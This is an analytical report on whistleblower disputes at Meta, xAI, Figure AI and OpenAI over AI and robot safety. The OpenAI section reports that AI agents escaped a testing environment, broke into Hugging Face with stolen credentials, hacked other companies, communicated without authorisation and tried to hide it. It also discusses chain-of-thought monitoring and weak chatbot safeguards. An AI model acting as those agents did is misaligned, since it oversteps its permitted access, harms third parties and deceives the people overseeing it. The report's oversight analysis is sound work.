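Internal messages from Meta became public through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, over sexual material reaching children on the company's platforms. The state obtained the messages through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. A court made the state's filing public on 26 January 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*.

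The messages concern AI companions, chatbots designed for friendly or romantic conversation, which Meta released in early 2024. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, supported stopping adults from creating romantic companions portrayed as under 18, because such companions "sexualize minors". Other staff wanted parents to be able to turn off the chatbots. In March 2024 one employee wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls", but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark's decision", a reference to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. In the same exchange, staff described work on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use.

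Storyboard18 points out that Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages, so the evidence of what he decided is second-hand. According to an internal summary from February 2024, he thought companions should be less restricted than the safety teams proposed, on the principle of "choice and non-censorship", but wanted to block sexually explicit conversations with younger teenagers. A manager who wants to end an argument may overstate what the chief executive has ruled, but the two messages are consistent with each other.

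Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the documents did not support New Mexico's case. He said they showed Zuckerberg directing that "explicit AIs shouldn't be available to younger users" and that adults should not be able to create under-18 companions for romance, according to Aaj English TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*.

If Stone is right, Davis got what she wanted on the second point. His statement does less to answer the other objections. It covers explicit chatbots, but the employees were also discussing romantic ones, and a chatbot can flirt with a 15-year-old without being explicit. The statement also does not address parental controls.

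The staff's requests were specific enough for Meta to act on. It could have written a rule against under-18 romantic characters into its policies and built an off switch for parents. Both would have been useful even if the chatbots had behaved well, so the case for them does not depend on hindsight. The messages date from about the time of the launch, before the public controversy. But Stone called them "select documents", and the complete threads might show that executives had reasons for refusing, such as believing that other protections would work better.

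Later evidence suggests that the staff had reason to worry. *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* reports that, according to documents shown at the New Mexico trial, Meta's chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70% of the time in the company's own tests. Testers often write prompts designed to make a chatbot fail, so this figure is not the share of teenagers' conversations that went wrong. It does show that the safeguards were weak when someone tried to get around them, as some teenagers would.

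Briefly's *Meta allowed minors access to sex-talking chatbots despite staff concerns, lawsuit alleges* reported that Meta has since removed teenagers' access to the companions. The control that staff asked for in early 2024 would have let parents remove their own children's access much sooner.

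## Safety complaints to managers that led to lawsuits at xAI and Figure AI

Meta's internal messages became public because a state sued the company, whereas xAI and Figure AI were sued by former employees. Devin Kim worked on xAI's chatbot Grok, and Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which builds humanoid robots. Each says he warned his managers about a danger several times and lost his job for it. The court complaint is the fullest record of each case.

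### Devin Kim's warnings about Grok

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and at first he reported directly to Elon Musk. He built a platform that staff used to collect training data and evaluate models. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead a team, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, instead of Musk. His lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight set out his version in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026).

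Kim says he started to complain that same month, just after xAI released an image model for Grok. He told Ba and Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, that AI safety had too few resources and too little support. In January 2025 he warned that Grok might give people usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons. He raised this again in July with Keiran Paster, who led a research team, and proposed stronger tests for biological risks and training the model to refuse dangerous questions.

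According to Kim, Ba responded to such concerns by saying that "AI safety is useless". Kim also says that in autumn 2024, before Ba became his manager, Ba said it was inevitable that "AI will kill us all anyway" and wanted to create a superintelligence as fast as possible. When Kim mentioned that Grok might help someone develop anthrax, Ba indicated that this was not a concern.

In June 2025 Kim and Hendrycks began studying whether Grok was politically biased and treated racial groups differently. Kim got Paster's approval first, because the subject was sensitive at xAI. On 8 July Grok produced antisemitic posts on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". Kim moved to the safety team full-time that month. In August he sent a report on discrimination to the legal department, and Ba received a copy. Kim presented his findings to Lily Lim, then the head of legal, and later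 to Musk.

On Friday 12 September Kim updated Musk on the project. According to Kim, Musk said in that meeting that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models, and Ba could not. On Monday evening Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim phoned Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for the dismissal. Ba had Kim end the call. An HR employee then took Kim's laptop and escorted him out. Kim and Hendrycks had planned to demonstrate their work to xAI's leaders that week. Late that night Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back, but Musk did not reply.

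### What Kim's complaint can establish

By signing the complaint, Kim's lawyer certified that there was some evidence for its factual claims, or probably would be once the lawyers could see xAI's records. Kim did not have to swear that the claims were true. His lawyers chose what to include and had no duty to mention any bad appraisal or quarrel with colleagues.

The main strength of Kim's account is that xAI could disprove much of it if it were false. Kim names seven people who heard his concerns, including Musk, and gives the date and room of his dismissal and some of what was said. Making up a story with that many witnesses would be very risky.

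Other parts of Kim's account lack detail. He alleges that Ba made and then withdrew a series of false accusations at the dismissal meeting, but the only reason he quotes is that the project was not working out. He also says that Ba argued with Hendrycks later that night and repeatedly changed his explanation, but Kim was not part of that conversation and does not list the explanations. If Ba did give contradictory reasons, listing them would help Kim a great deal.

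Hendrycks would be an important witness because he was on the phone for part of the meeting. He also co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president the week before the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). xAI's lawyers would surely mention that connection. But if Kim's account of the call is accurate, Hendrycks took his side more than eight months before the appointment.

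Kim filed the lawsuit on 9 June 2026, three days before the planned stock market debut of SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February and is also a defendant. The timing has no bearing on why Ba fired him, though it also invites suspicion because it probably drew more attention to the case and put more pressure on SpaceX to settle.

Kim's account of Musk is harder to accept in full. He says Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored these instructions. Kim alleges that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests required under European Union rules, until Musk intervened. But Kim also connects the MechaHitler posts to Musk's stated aim of making Grok reject anything "woke". Musk may have wanted safety tests and also given orders that made the model less safe. Kim's lawyers have a reason to stress Musk's support for testing, because an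 employee who carried out the chief executive's wishes is a more sympathetic plaintiff than one who resisted them. And if Musk read Kim's message on the night of the dismissal, he let Ba's decision stand.

Kim also accuses xAI of firing him partly to stop his shares from vesting. The company could have had both motives, but a financial motive would make the firing weaker evidence of retaliation for his safety complaints.

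xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when a reporter asked them about the suit. In October 2026 Kim repeated his main accusations to the New York City Council, as Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reported. He also said that the company had pressed him to bypass safety features. His complaint describes no such episode, though it refers once to a "refusal to participate in violations". Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of government relations at SpaceX, told the same hearing that she did not know about his firing. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath. Kang reports no evidence for that, and a government relations manager may well know nothing about a dismissal at a company that SpaceX had not yet bought. Her answer leaves the companies without a public explanation of why Ba let Kim go.

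No news report up to early December 2026 mentions a formal answer from the companies, a ruling, or an attempt to move the case to arbitration, where a private arbitrator would decide it instead of a jury. The court's file may well contain some of these, because a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

### Objections to Grok's image features

Kim complained in December 2024, just after the image model's release. His lawyers say he was objecting to how little support xAI gave to safety in general, and he does not claim to have warned about any particular kind of picture. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that in the months after his dismissal, there was a worldwide uproar over people using Grok to digitally undress others. In court records described by KQED, one person alleged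 that her father had used Grok to turn pictures of her as a minor into sexual images.

Kim's lawyers overstate his foresight when they call his concerns "remarkably prescient". His warning about resources was too general to count as predicting the images, since it would have looked right after almost any scandal. His warning to Ba that Grok favored some racial groups over others was more specific. But by his own account, the MechaHitler posts came from xAI's clumsy attempt to correct a supposed bias with new instructions, so he had identified a fault in the model but hadn't predicted the effect of trying to fix it.

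Kim also says that most of the safety team left xAI after his dismissal. He does not say why they left, so their departures are not evidence that they objected to the image features.

### Robert Gruendel's tests at Figure AI

Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes Gruendel's complaint, in which he says he found in his first week that Figure had no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. The only other person responsible for workers' safety was an outside contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing. Gruendel's relations with his managers began well, and Brett Adcock, the chief executive, and Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer, approved a safety plan he drew up. But they told him that they disliked written product requirements, an attitude he considered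 abnormal in machine safety.

Early in 2025 Adcock asked Gruendel what it would take to put the robots in people's homes. He wrote a second plan and called a meeting about it, which Adcock skipped. Gruendel sent Adcock a shorter version and got no answer. His regular safety meetings with Adcock went from weekly to fortnightly, then monthly, then quarterly, according to Landymore, in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*.

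Gruendel also presented a safety plan to investors. He says it helped persuade them to fund Figure, and that Edelberg then gutted it, although it was supposed to be "unchangeable". Gruendel told the company's leaders that the cuts "could be interpreted as fraudulent". Investors expect young companies to change their plans often, but the accusation is much more serious if Figure had told them that this plan was fixed and then kept quiet about the cuts while it was still taking their money. In September 2025 the company announced that it had raised more than $1 billion.

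In July 2025 Gruendel measured how hard the Figure 02 robot could hit. He says it moved at "super-human speed" and struck with twenty times the force needed to cause pain. By his calculation, that was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. News accounts of the filing do not explain how he set up the test, such as which part of the robot struck the sensor or whether the robot was doing a normal work task. Factories have used machines powerful enough to kill for decades, but they usually keep people away from them with fences and automatic stops. A humanoid robot is supposed to work next to people, so Figure could not rely on fences in the long run.

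Many of Gruendel's requests were therefore meant to keep staff away from the robots or make it possible to stop them. He wrote to Adcock on Slack that the robot could inflict "severe permanent injury on humans", and says he received no reply. He told Edelberg that the company needed to move people away from the robots immediately. He says a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door. In another incident, a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head, according to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. Gruendel created an anonymous survey for staff to report injuries and near misses, and some employees took their concerns directly to him.

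He also pushed for a certified emergency stop button. He says Figure agreed at first and then dropped the certification. In August he discovered that the company had removed another safety feature from the robot because Edelberg did not like how it looked.

These hazards extended beyond the laboratory. Figure later announced that its Figure 02 robots had worked for 11 months on an assembly line at a BMW plant in the United States. In November 2026 Adcock said the company had well over a thousand robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). It would be easy to lose track of near misses among that many people and machines without a working reporting system.

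### The raise and the dismissal

Gruendel says that the day after the impact tests, Figure's vice-president of growth told him he was getting a raise of $10,000 a year and praised his "continued growth and impact". Within about two months, on 2 September, the same man dismissed him. The vice-president cited a "change in direction", according to DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's note on the case. Gruendel had sent his most detailed written warnings a few days before his dismissal.

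When he sued, a Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had fired him for "poor performance" and would "thoroughly discredit" his allegations in court.

If Gruendel can produce the note about his raise, Figure will need to explain what went wrong between a manager's praise for his work in July and his dismissal in September. The raise may have been routine, a vice-president of growth may know little about the quality of safety engineering, and Gruendel may have missed deadlines or fallen out with colleagues over the summer. The change in the stated reason for his dismissal, from "change in direction" to "poor performance", is weaker evidence than it looks, since managers dismissing someone often choose a bland phrase to avoid an argument. Figure needs written criticism of his work from before he sent his last warnings.

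Gruendel filed his complaint in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). More than a year later, none of his claims had gone to trial. News outlets have not reported a counterclaim by Figure, although filing one would be consistent with the company's promise to discredit him.

Kim and Gruendel both use an older California statute that protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. They cannot rely on SB 53 because they lost their jobs before it took effect. Gruendel's warnings fit the older statute fairly easily, since employers have a legal duty to keep their staff safe. Kim has to connect a chatbot's possible answers to laws on explosives, discrimination and consumer protection. He argues, for example, that Grok would give weapons information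 to users whose violent intentions xAI knew or had reason to know about. He has to prove only that he had reasonable cause to think xAI broke one of these laws, not that it did.

### What discovery could add

Kim needs discovery, the process that exposed Meta's messages, more than most plaintiffs do, because xAI probably holds most of what he wrote at work. The company took his laptop and cut off his access on the evening Ba fired him. In both cases, a few records could resolve much of the dispute.

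| Disputed or unknown point | Records that would help |
|---|---|
| Whether Ba decided to dismiss Kim before or after Kim's meeting with Musk on 12 September | Ba's dated messages to HR |
| Why Ba dismissed Kim | HR's notes of the meeting; testimony from Ba and Hendrycks |
| What Musk had told Ba to do about safety testing | Musk's messages to Ba |
| How hard Figure 02 could hit, and under what conditions | The data and any video from the July 2025 tests |
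| How much Edelberg cut from the safety plan, and whether investors knew | Dated versions of the plan; Figure's messages to investors |
| Whether Gruendel performed poorly | His appraisals; the July note about his raise |

The dates matter most in Kim's case. If Ba asked HR in August to prepare Kim's dismissal, neither the planned demonstration nor Musk's remarks on the Friday can have prompted the request, though Kim's earlier complaints still could have. If Ba first mentioned the dismissal that weekend, Kim's version is much more convincing.

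xAI may be able to withhold some of the evidence from Kim's lawyers. He sent his report on discrimination to xAI's legal department, and a company can often withhold messages in which staff ask its lawyers for advice. This protection does not cover the underlying facts, such as how Grok treated different racial groups, and xAI would find it harder to claim the protection for a copy that went to Ba for ordinary business reasons. Still, an employee who raises a concern only with the legal department may later have trouble showing a jury what the warning said.

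Judges often let companies keep documents from discovery confidential, so the public may see only those that lawyers later use in a motion or at trial. If the parties settle before then, the public may never see any of them. Arbitration would make even less public, because it usually allows less discovery and takes place in private.

### When the manager is the subject of the complaint

A manager is often the best person to hear a safety concern. Ba and Adcock already had some of the technical background and could act without waiting for a committee. Ba could have ordered stronger biological tests the same day, and Adcock did approve Gruendel's first plan.

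Kim was asking Ba to accept that Ba had neglected safety, and Gruendel was asking Adcock and Edelberg to slow down a product they wanted to sell. Managers in that position have to judge criticism of their own decisions, and they can stop the criticism by removing the critic. This can go wrong even when they are honest, because an executive who sincerely believes that safety work is a waste of time will also believe that the person doing it is performing badly.

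Kim took his concerns beyond Ba to the safety adviser, a research leader, the head of legal and finally Musk, which may have made his position worse. If his account of the 12 September meeting is right, Musk was already questioning whether Ba understood how xAI evaluated its models, and Ba had reason to see Kim's reports as a threat to his standing. Leopold Aschenbrenner described something similar at OpenAI, where directors questioned executives about security after reading his memo. Going over a manager's head makes a concern more likely to be addressed, but the manager can still punish the employee unless the person above steps in. Hendrycks objected to the dismissal while it was happening, but as an adviser he apparently had no power to prevent it.

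Gruendel had even fewer people to turn to, because Adcock, who left his messages unanswered, was the chief executive. Only the board could overrule Adcock, and news accounts of the lawsuit don't mention Gruendel approaching it. Gruendel's title made him responsible for product safety, but he evidently lacked the authority to keep staff away from a robot or stop an engineer from removing a safety feature.

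A company could reduce the conflict and still keep managers involved. It could require them to answer serious safety concerns in writing, and require an executive outside their chain of command to approve the dismissal of anyone who had raised one in the previous few months. Some poor performers would complain about safety just to protect themselves, and the executive would have to read their files and let those dismissals go ahead. This might delay each dismissal by a week or two, and at xAI a one-week delay would have let Kim give his demonstration.

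## Three OpenAI safety researchers dismissed in autumn 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in the same week. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni say they lost their jobs over conversations with people outside the company, which they regarded as part of their work, whereas Kim and Gruendel say their companies punished them for warnings to their own managers. Wang says OpenAI objected to her access to an executive's email. OpenAI says that all three broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns.

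### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a testing environment. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI's agents also hacked other companies that summer. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the agents communicated with one another without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done.

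OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, to investigate. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its internal records of the incident. Their report, published in late August, described the scale of the attack and how far the agents had misbehaved. The researchers called their investigation "brief", and many people in the field wanted evaluators to have more access in future.

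On 12 September Altman promised to expand that access, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. On 22 September OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The principles give the company time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it. They were written for assessors, but the dispute that became public on 1 October was partly about what OpenAI's own staff could tell those assessors.

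### What each researcher says happened

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that describes their jobs and answers some of the accusations. Each also posted a shorter account on X.

Korbak worked on chain-of-thought monitorability. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a person or another model can read it for signs of cheating or a harmful plan. Monitoring works only if the written reasoning stays readable and reflects what the model is doing. Monitorability had fallen in OpenAI's Astra models, and Korbak had been looking for the cause. He was also METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

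He says he learned in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. By his account, the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, and nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, or put the reason in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

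Balesni co-founded Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and other misbehaviour, before he joined OpenAI. He too worked on monitorability and the Hugging Face investigation. He was also trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which meant talking to people at rival companies and other organisations.

Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and he denies ever sharing any. His account doesn't establish whether OpenAI believed he had breached his duty to protect its intellectual property or only that he had shown poor judgement by talking so much to outsiders.

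According to the letter, Balesni discussed the cross-company work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He therefore agrees that he gave documents to outsiders. His defence depends on whether OpenAI had approved the sharing and whether he removed enough sensitive detail. Comparing the shared documents with the originals would settle the second question.

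Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. There, she helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which gave its name to the July open letter in which AI staff called for slower development.

Her account concerns her access to an executive's email, not METR. OpenAI had given her the access so that she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT failed to do so and she could not remove it herself. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own without distinguishing them. She says she opened a sensitive email by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end her access.

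Wang's account is the easiest of the three to check. If it is true, OpenAI has records of two requests to IT, a message sent promptly to the executive, and a server log showing that only one sensitive email was opened. A log showing dozens of opened messages would be hard to reconcile with her account.

### OpenAI's account

In OpenAI's first statement, a spokesperson told CBS News that the company's investigation had "confirmed that these individuals mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company also described a pattern of misconduct. Some early reports suggested that material had gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

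OpenAI answered the researchers' letter on 9 October, saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes the statement most fully. In it, OpenAI alleged "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. It said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never dismissed an employee for raising concerns. It also called the outcome deeply sad and praised the three for their contributions and willingness to challenge ideas.

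In a separate statement to NPR, OpenAI said the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. "Went beyond" most naturally means some of it involved that work. This supports Korbak's recollection that OpenAI objected to his dealings with METR, though not his view that he had done nothing wrong. OpenAI had told Forlini less, and had not linked the dismissals to METR.

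OpenAI's claim of repeated violations is hard to reconcile with Wang's account of one accidental click. OpenAI may have found other conduct that it never raised with her, or it may have been describing the three researchers as a group. It may also have counted the unused access and the opened email as separate violations.

OpenAI could have good reasons for keeping the details private. Describing a leaked secret can spread it further, and a company that publicly accuses named people may have to defend the accusations in court. But OpenAI could still tell the three researchers privately what it accuses them of. Balesni has publicly invited it to send each of them a letter with the dates, documents and rules in question, so that they can respond. He expects that it won't, because he thinks the stated reasons for the dismissals are a pretext.

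The two sides also disagree about how clear the rules were. OpenAI says they were clear, while the letter says the investigation was unprecedented and the company was still writing its internal policies during it. They could both be right if OpenAI had a clear general rule, such as a ban on sending out details of unreleased models without approval, but no settled guidance on how it applied to investigators the company had invited in. Korbak's instructions from the summer would show which rule he was supposed to follow.

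METR received whatever he sent and could help clarify his case, but it declined to comment when NPR asked. An evaluator in that position has reason to be careful, because it may have a duty of confidentiality to the company, and OpenAI was then finalising contracts with outside assessors.

### The press leak and the board memo

The letter also responds to accusations that the three had heard about indirectly. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a secret technique behind Astra and the concerns it raised. The researchers say they were not the source and do not know who was. They add that the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree limits on models that nobody can monitor.

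The point about motive is sensible, because rival companies are less likely to negotiate openly with people they suspect of talking to the press. But someone who had lost patience with negotiation could still have leaked. The denial would matter less if OpenAI never suspected the researchers, and its October statements, as quoted in the press, do not mention the article.

The letter also mentions a rumour about "a shared board-level memo". The researchers say OpenAI never raised this with them, and that they believe the rumour is based on a mistaken assumption. They don't explain what the memo was or who is supposed to have shared it. Wang wrote that staff were hearing "vague rumors" intended to discredit the three.

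### The letter's requests and OpenAI's agreement

The researchers addressed their letter to three bodies that they said had oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI: the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They had lost their jobs by then, but they still wrote first to the people inside OpenAI with the authority to act. They did not ask for their jobs back or for compensation. They asked OpenAI to:

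- keep its public promise to embed outside auditors in the company, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to end or restrict its work with METR;
- stop pursuing developments that make its most advanced models harder to monitor, for as long as it relies on monitoring for safety;
- publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

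OpenAI had these requests before the researchers published their letter on 8 October. An unnamed research leader wrote in a memo to staff on Wednesday 7 October that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. OpenAI agreed with them again in its statement of 9 October and said it would announce details of its contracts with outside assessors in the coming weeks.

The agreement between OpenAI and the researchers is narrower than it sounds. OpenAI said that keeping advanced models monitorable would take a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. The researchers wanted OpenAI and its rivals to go further and hold back any development that made monitoring worse. A company could sincerely support an industry-wide commitment and still release a less monitorable model while waiting for others to sign.

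A test would make the promise easier to check. OpenAI could plant examples of misbehaviour, measure how often a monitor catches them by reading a model's reasoning, and refuse to release any model that scores clearly below its predecessor. It would need to keep the test consistent from one model to the next, because a change of method could hide a falling score.

Of the requests, OpenAI could have met the one for clear rules most quickly, without reinstating anybody or admitting a mistake. Clear rules would also have let the remaining staff know which conversations were safe.

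The company replied in a post on X and in the research leader's memo. If its members first read the investigation file, the Safety and Security Committee could give a reply that carried more weight, because it is part of the board rather than the management that decided on the dismissals. The committee could ask whether anyone whose work the three had criticised took part in dismissing them, and whether OpenAI had treated similar lapses by other employees the same way.

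### Which concerns came before the dismissals

Most of the evidence that the researchers raised safety warnings before their dismissal comes from the letter. This evidence is weaker than headlines suggested, as they often described the researchers as having lost their jobs over such warnings.

| Concern | Inside OpenAI before the dismissals | After the dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced models are becoming harder to monitor | Korbak studied the cause; Balesni discussed limits across the industry with executives and board members | The letter asks OpenAI to halt developments that make this worse |
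| Outside evaluators need access | Korbak and Balesni worked on the Hugging Face investigation; the letter describes no earlier complaint about access | The letter warns that OpenAI may restrict METR |
| Rules on contact with evaluators are unclear | OpenAI was still writing policies, according to the letter, which describes no earlier complaint about them | The letter asks for clear rules |
| Staff are afraid to speak | The letter describes an open culture until the dismissals | The letter makes this its main complaint |
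| Wang could still read an executive's email | Wang says she told IT twice and the executive once | Wang says OpenAI gave this as the reason for dismissing her |

The three had started a position paper about their monitoring concerns, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, before they joined OpenAI, so the company probably knew their views when it hired them. Senior people there shared at least some of those views. The letter quotes public remarks by "Jakub", apparently Jakub Pachocki, a leader of OpenAI's research, that monitorability is fragile and getting worse. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have dismissed them just for believing this. It might have dismissed them for pressing for binding limits on its future models, because those limits could delay a product.

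The letter does not identify any warning that one of the three gave a manager and the manager rejected, whereas Kim and Gruendel both give dates, recipients and replies for their warnings. Balesni describes a project that he thought his superiors supported, and he believes the company dismissed the three for putting safety before its near-term interests. If he is right, OpenAI punished them for how they did their safety work, and the dismissals may not have stemmed from any one complaint. OpenAI praised their willingness to speak up, which suggests that they had voiced disagreements, but the praise does not show what they disagreed about.

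Wang's last row is also an internal report, though a modest one. An old permission that lets an employee read an executive's email is a security weakness, and by her account she reported it both before and after it caused a problem. Companies want staff who open the wrong email to report it quickly. If OpenAI dismissed her for the mistake she reported, other employees have a reason not to report theirs.

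### Why work with outside evaluators is risky for staff

An employee who reports a danger to a manager keeps the information inside the company, but one who works with an outside evaluator has to share some sensitive information for the evaluator to do its job. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treated this difference as central to the case.

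Suppose an evaluator notices a gap in the records of an AI agent's activity and asks the company's contact to explain it. The gap exists because an unreleased monitoring tool was switched off that day. If the contact mentions the tool, a manager may later call this a leak of confidential technology. If the contact refuses to answer, the evaluator may conclude that the company is hiding something and say so in its report. Asking a lawyer would be safer, but a reply could take days in an investigation that lasts only a few weeks. A contact has to make many decisions like this, often in a quick message or during a call.

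The contact's managers judge those decisions later, possibly after the company's attitude to openness has changed. The company may have wanted openness in August, when it needed the public to trust the investigation, but may have become more cautious by October, after an embarrassing report or a leak to the press. The researchers similarly complain that conduct considered normal "last month" might now be grounds for dismissal.

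OpenAI's staff had some warning of this from the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also said that the sharing OpenAI called a leak was normal practice. A cautious employee might have concluded that informal custom offers little protection. But Aschenbrenner had asked outsiders for comments on his own document, whereas OpenAI had invited METR to investigate and made Korbak the contact.

SB 53 was in force when the three lost their jobs, and their work probably made them covered employees, so they could try to claim its protection. But the act does not protect reports to outside evaluators such as METR. If Korbak had told both his manager and METR about the same danger, the act could have protected only his report to the manager.

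OpenAI's assurance that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns leaves a similar gap, because answering an evaluator's questions is different from raising a concern. A company could dismiss its contact for being too frank with METR and still accurately say that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

Before an investigation starts, a company could reduce the risk by writing down what an evaluator may see and naming someone to decide borderline requests within hours. It could also promise not to dismiss a contact for an honest mistake within those limits. A shared channel that the company's lawyers could read would keep a record of everything the contact and the evaluator sent through it. But people tend to say less when a lawyer is reading, and an evaluator may learn most from an engineer who speaks freely.

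### METR's access since October

OpenAI did not use the dismissals to end its work with METR, which was the most specific fear expressed in the letter. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations that would place assessors inside the company. The assessors are to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models.

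OpenAI also chose the organisation that Balesni had helped to found, so the company had probably not turned against outside safety groups in general. It could still have objected to how particular employees dealt with those groups, which is what Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them.

The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would keep evaluators but give them much less access, and that fear has more support. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that AI safety researchers said the new programme fell far short of the company's promises. Altman had pledged "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but he too concluded that the programme did not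 meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI had presented it as fulfilling a different set of promises, the White House Accord, and had not mentioned the pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from the pledge, and hoped he was wrong.

The limits may have nothing to do with the dismissals. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into other people's systems, so the company might have been nervous about giving outsiders broad access to its own, and pilots usually start small. Showing a connection would require an earlier plan that offered METR more and a record of why OpenAI changed it.

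The programme's protocols cover disputes, publication, and discussions between assessors and employees. About six weeks after dismissing the researchers, OpenAI was therefore writing down at least some of the rules they had asked for. This only weakly supports their claim that the earlier rules were incomplete, because a new programme would have needed its own rules anyway.

### Whether the dismissals silenced other staff

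The three say that their former colleagues became afraid to speak and to work with outsiders after the dismissals. They were no longer at OpenAI, so they must have relied on what colleagues told them, and they had an interest in showing that OpenAI's decision did damage. But frightened employees are unlikely to give their names to a reporter, and they might first tell friends who had just left.

Forlini described a debate inside OpenAI in early October about why the company had dismissed the three, which suggests that some staff were still willing to question the decision. But arguing with colleagues about a dismissal is much less risky than sending a document to METR a week after OpenAI removed METR's contact.

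The research leader's memo might have reassured people who already trusted the management, but the missing details were a problem for others. If the three had done something plainly outrageous, colleagues who knew what it was could conclude that they themselves were safe. Without knowing, a careful employee may avoid anything resembling what Korbak or Balesni did, including work that OpenAI wants done. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing anyone's case by publishing examples of what staff may and may not share with an evaluator.

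OpenAI's directors could look for a change by comparing the number of anonymous reports they receive under SB 53 before and after October. The result would be ambiguous. Reports might fall because staff were afraid or because there were fewer problems, and they might rise because staff no longer trusted their managers and were reporting anonymously instead. The embedded assessors could privately ask employees whether they had withheld anything from an evaluator since the dismissals.

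## How to judge whether a dismissal was retaliation

OpenAI and the three safety researchers disagree about why it dismissed them. An employer retaliates only if it takes adverse action because an employee raised a concern. Outsiders can often establish that the dismissal came after the concern, but they rarely see why the manager made the decision.

The timing of a dismissal proves little by itself, especially for safety staff. Suppose a company's safety testers each report a concern about once a month, and it dismisses five of them in a year for theft or poor work. All five will probably have raised a concern in the weeks before they left, even though that was not why they were dismissed. An employee who expects to be dismissed may also complain in the hope of protection, and a bad relationship with a manager can lead to both the complaint and the dismissal. A long gap does not rule out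 retaliation either, because a manager can wait a year before acting.
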